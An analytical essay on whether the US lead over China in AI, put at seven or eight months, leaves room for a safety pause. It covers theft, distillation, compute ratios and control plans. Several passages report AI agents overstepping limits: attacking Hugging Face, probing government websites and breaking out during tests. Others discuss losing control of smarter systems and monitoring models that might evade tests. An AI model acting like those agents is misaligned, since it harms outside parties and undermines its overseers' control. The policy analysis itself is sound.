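Epoch AI puts the average US lead since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier. That is about a third of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hoped for, and roughly four times the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety.

### What remains after a delay

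A leader that keeps one month in reserve can use six months of a seven-month lead for safety work, or seven months of an eight-month lead, as long as nobody steals its secrets. The table shows where the US would stand after a delay of three or six months. Two rows assume a theft that shortens its lead by three months. The last row assumes that a rival steals the finished model or all the algorithmic secrets. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the secrets alone would move a rival forward about twelve months, more than the whole lead.

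| Lead | Lost to theft | After a three-month delay | After a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | none | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 8 months | none | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind |
| 8 months | 3 months | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 7 or 8 months | all of it | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |

The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner wanted just fits into a seven-month lead if nothing leaks and the estimate of the lead is right. Most measurements of the lead since 2025 fall between four and nine months. If the real lead were four months, a six-month delay would put the US two months behind. A three-month delay is much safer, because the US would still be ahead if the lead had been overestimated or a moderate theft had shortened it, though not if both had happened.

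How much of its lead a government keeps in reserve matters just as much. With a lead of seven or eight months, a government that insisted on staying six months ahead could spend only one or two months on safety work. Amodei suggested in 2025 using a quarter of a two-year lead, and a quarter of an eight-month lead is two months.

The real lead may be longer than the measured one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, a personal estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The measured gap already reflects ordinary copying, such as distillation, so only a new theft counts as a further loss of lead.

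### Would Chinese developers overtake a leader that slowed down?

These calculations assume that Chinese developers would keep their pace while the US paused. Lintz doubted that anyone could determine whether they would, but researchers have since tried.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute used the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, to estimate that Chinese companies can make up about 6.5 of those months by copying.

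ChinaTalk estimates that the total help is somewhat larger, because Chinese developers can also use efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, and can buy reinforcement learning data and practice environments a few months late at a fraction of the price. It concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

The next table applies these figures to a complete American halt that begins with a seven-month lead.

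| Length of the halt | Chinese developers need no help | They copy American models already on sale | They can copy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US 4 ahead | US 4 ahead | US 7 ahead |
| 6 months | US 1 ahead | US 1 ahead | US 7 ahead |
| 12 months | US 5 behind | level | US 1–2 ahead |
| 18 months | US 11 behind | US 4–5 behind | US 4–5 behind |

During the halt, Chinese developers who need no help close the gap by one month each month and pass the US after seven months. Those who rely on copying catch up just as fast, because the American models already on sale remain available. They then have nothing left to copy, and they move ahead only after 13 or 14 months, when their own compute can support a better model. If American companies could prevent all copying from the first day, Chinese developers would be unable to improve on their existing models for about half a year, until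 their own compute supported better ones.

The last column is a limiting case, because real developers would not stop completely and the calculation assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Still, the table separates the danger of losing the lead from the danger of China pulling ahead, which people often treat as one. A six-month halt would use up most of the lead unless the US could stop the copying. Whether China would then pull ahead depends on how well its developers can work without an American model to follow.

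There is good evidence of heavy copying, especially in coding. MiniMax, which sought agentic coding skills, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. In September, Anthropic disclosed an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Copying may also save more than it did when DeepSeek trained R1, because it helps most with the stages after pre-training. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that those stages took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that they will take 55 per cent by late 2026.

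V3 and K3 are the main evidence that their developers did more than copy, because copying alone cannot produce a large base model. But strong engineering does not make up for a shortage of chips, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies short of compute to find better algorithms sooner.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious users. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI's testers, who used to recover hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time, now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If Chinese progress slows markedly over the next year, these measures will be one likely reason. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and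 anyone running a coding model can still see its edits and commands when its reasoning is hidden. So the middle column of the table is probably the most accurate for now.

The US could also slow down without stopping. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so on the institute's figures each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of lead. If American companies gave up half the compute they use for development, they would lose about three months once and then advance at their old rate. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, they would lose six months. In both cases they would stay ahead of a rival that started seven months behind, but dangerous systems would arrive only three to six months later than otherwise.

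American companies could also finish models on time and test them for longer before release. If they waited six more months before each release, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would protect the public from an untested model, but not from dangers that arise inside the company, where the model already exists.

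Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar view using a different ratio. He estimates that the US has nine times China's AI compute and argues that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. He also considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies could not. If three American companies split the US compute equally and China put all of its compute into one project, each company would have only three times as much compute as the Chinese project. At the institute's rate, that is a lead of about five months, compared with about ten for the US as a whole.

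People who fear a US slowdown often also cite Chinese talent and electricity, but Qian thinks neither could produce a sudden Chinese surge while the US slowed down. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI.

### Why a month during an intelligence explosion may count for more

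In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. For illustration, suppose that AI progress becomes ten times faster once a developer's systems can do AI research, and that the follower gets there seven months after the leader. The leader runs at the faster pace for two months and then stops. The table gives progress in months at today's pace.

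| Months since the leader's explosion began | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 | 25 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | none |

The leader can pause for seven months before the follower catches up, the same as if it had paused before the explosion. But it would spend those months studying systems 20 months more advanced, and it could also use them for safety research. Amodei makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researching the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

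Waiting is risky because the lead can disappear suddenly. Five months into its halt, the leader in the example still seems to be 20 months ahead, but two months later it has no lead. A government that judged the race by comparing capabilities would feel safe for too long. The size of the reserve also depends on how it is measured, because the follower makes ten months of ordinary progress in the last month before it catches up.

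Rules that directly slow an intelligence explosion can gain more time than their length suggests. One example is a waiting period during which a newly trained model is barred from helping to develop its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled such a rule starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, which have wide uncertainty.

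| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delays accumulate because delaying each new model also delays its use in building the next. By contrast, Lifland estimates that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

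### Plans written for a short lead

After R1, several researchers stopped assuming that the US would have two years to spare. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) graded plans by the political support each needs and the time it provides for safety work.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | governments, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years |
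| B | the US government | 1–3 years |
| C | the leading AI company, by spending its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | nobody, though a small team inside the company gets some compute | almost none |

A lead of seven or eight months over China corresponds to Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on alignment and then quickly hands that work over to AI systems, even if the handover is "janky". But the lead in Plan C is the company's lead over all its rivals, including American ones, so it is shorter than the national lead over China.

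Developers would also have to choose when in the transition to spend those few months. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of research priorities, discusses pausing as soon as developers might be unable to control a smarter system. Under Plan C, it favors going further before pausing and accepting some risk of losing control along the way, which leaves more time to make the handover safe. This plan depends on the systems cooperating until the pause. A longer lead would allow a pause at both points.

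*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, deals with a short lead differently. In the ending where the US slows down, the government combines the leading American projects, which gives the merged project more compute to spend on safety. Outside researchers then switch to a kind of system whose reasoning people can read. Merging the projects answers the objection that American companies race each other. It would also keep the US from losing its advantage if China pooled its compute, a possibility Parrack considers. The merger requires a president willing to take control of the industry.

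*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, relies on the threat of mutual sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the threat works, the US can slow down safely without a lead, because China would not dare to rush to build superintelligence in the meantime. But a government can only sabotage projects it has found, and DeepSeek's small training cluster suggests that some may be hard to find.

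Lifland considers any plan based on the American lead too weak. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and he doubts that people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. The lead would therefore provide time for diplomacy. In the middle column of the halt table, negotiators would have 13 or 14 months before China pulled ahead, but China would already be level with the US for the last six or seven.

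### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

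NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he wanted to use the time for. Companies would improve their monitoring and the isolation of their test environments, which he calls operational excellence. They would also do more alignment research, study what happens inside models, and develop tests that a model cannot evade. The operational work suits a lead of a few months best, whereas nobody can say how many months alignment research needs. In La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic reports having fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved over 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and security.

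Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have," he wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes. He argued that if the US slowed down by more than its lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, so he wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also urged Washington to cut Chinese buyers off from advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

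His figures are difficult to reconcile. By his own later account, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If pacing cannot last longer than the lead, it could provide at most one year, not an extra two, and would use up the whole lead. He could close the difference only if export controls lengthened the lead, Chinese developers slowed down when they had less to copy, or China agreed to slow down too. The first two are uncertain and the last depends on Beijing.

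On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a longer lead how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. Someone who wants the lead "as large as possible" has a reason to indefinitely postpone using it for safety work. Amodei at least states a limit, since he would slow down by up to the length of the lead, but he does not say how much of the lead he would keep.

### What the developers did

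Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, took effect in February 2026. It made a pause depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors, which turned Aschenbrenner's reasoning into a company rule. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom be met.

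Some companies paused training anyway. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer after break-ins by its models during tests. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models because its agents had probed American government websites.

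These pauses show that a company will stop when it has lost control of something, even with competitors close behind. They are weak evidence that a company will choose to use a lead for safety work, because a developer whose agents are attacking outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop whether it is two months ahead or two years.

Anthropic's next step was more voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay. However, the Hugging Face attack had helped persuade him that the industry should slow down. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and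 began testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model could work on future ones.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, while Lifland's figure is only two or three days. They are measuring different things. A company can lose customers and prestige in six weeks, but the delay hardly postpones the arrival of dangerous systems if the company continues its other research. Lifland considers the waiting period more valuable, if Anthropic keeps it throughout an intelligence explosion. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

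If Anthropic lost ground, it was probably to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Chinese models did not obviously gain. Estimates that Ahmed reported in late November put them six to seven months behind, no closer than in the summer. But these estimates can easily be wrong by a month or two, so they would not show the effect of a few weeks of partial pauses, and models released in the autumn had mostly finished training before the pauses began.

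Anthropic has another reason to stay ahead. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the strategy also draws competitors into a race to superintelligence, and considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate. A company that believes its influence depends on being first will find it hard to give up that position for safety, especially when the benefit is uncertain.

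No developer has yet stopped all capability research for months without an accident forcing it to. In his November essay, Amodei called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants companies to slow down together under a law, so that none falls behind by being careful.

### What the two governments did

Donald Trump opposed slowing down, saying that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). At the end of September, his administration nevertheless agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. Amodei welcomed the accord because it called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary and asks the companies to check their work rather than slow it.

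Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's proposal to slow AI development as hostile. TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* reported that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised fearmongering and confrontation, and that the Communist Party newspaper Global Times compared the plan to Cold War tactics. Amodei had told CBS News that the hardest dilemma his proposal faced was that China might not slow down. The essay containing his proposal also asked for tighter chip controls, which made Chinese agreement less likely, though without them the US would have had a smaller lead to give up by slowing down.

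China Daily, a state newspaper, responded by accusing the American companies of trying "to blunt China's AI advance", but it also wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China's standards agency had itself warned that AI might develop beyond human control.

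When Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on AI. In November, Trump and Xi also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The hotline is similar to the "no-surprise rule" that Schmidt suggested in 2024. It could make a pause after an accident less risky, since a government that knew why its rival had stopped could check its own systems for the same fault. But neither government would learn from it how fast the other was moving, which is what a country pausing for six months with a seven-month lead would most need to know.
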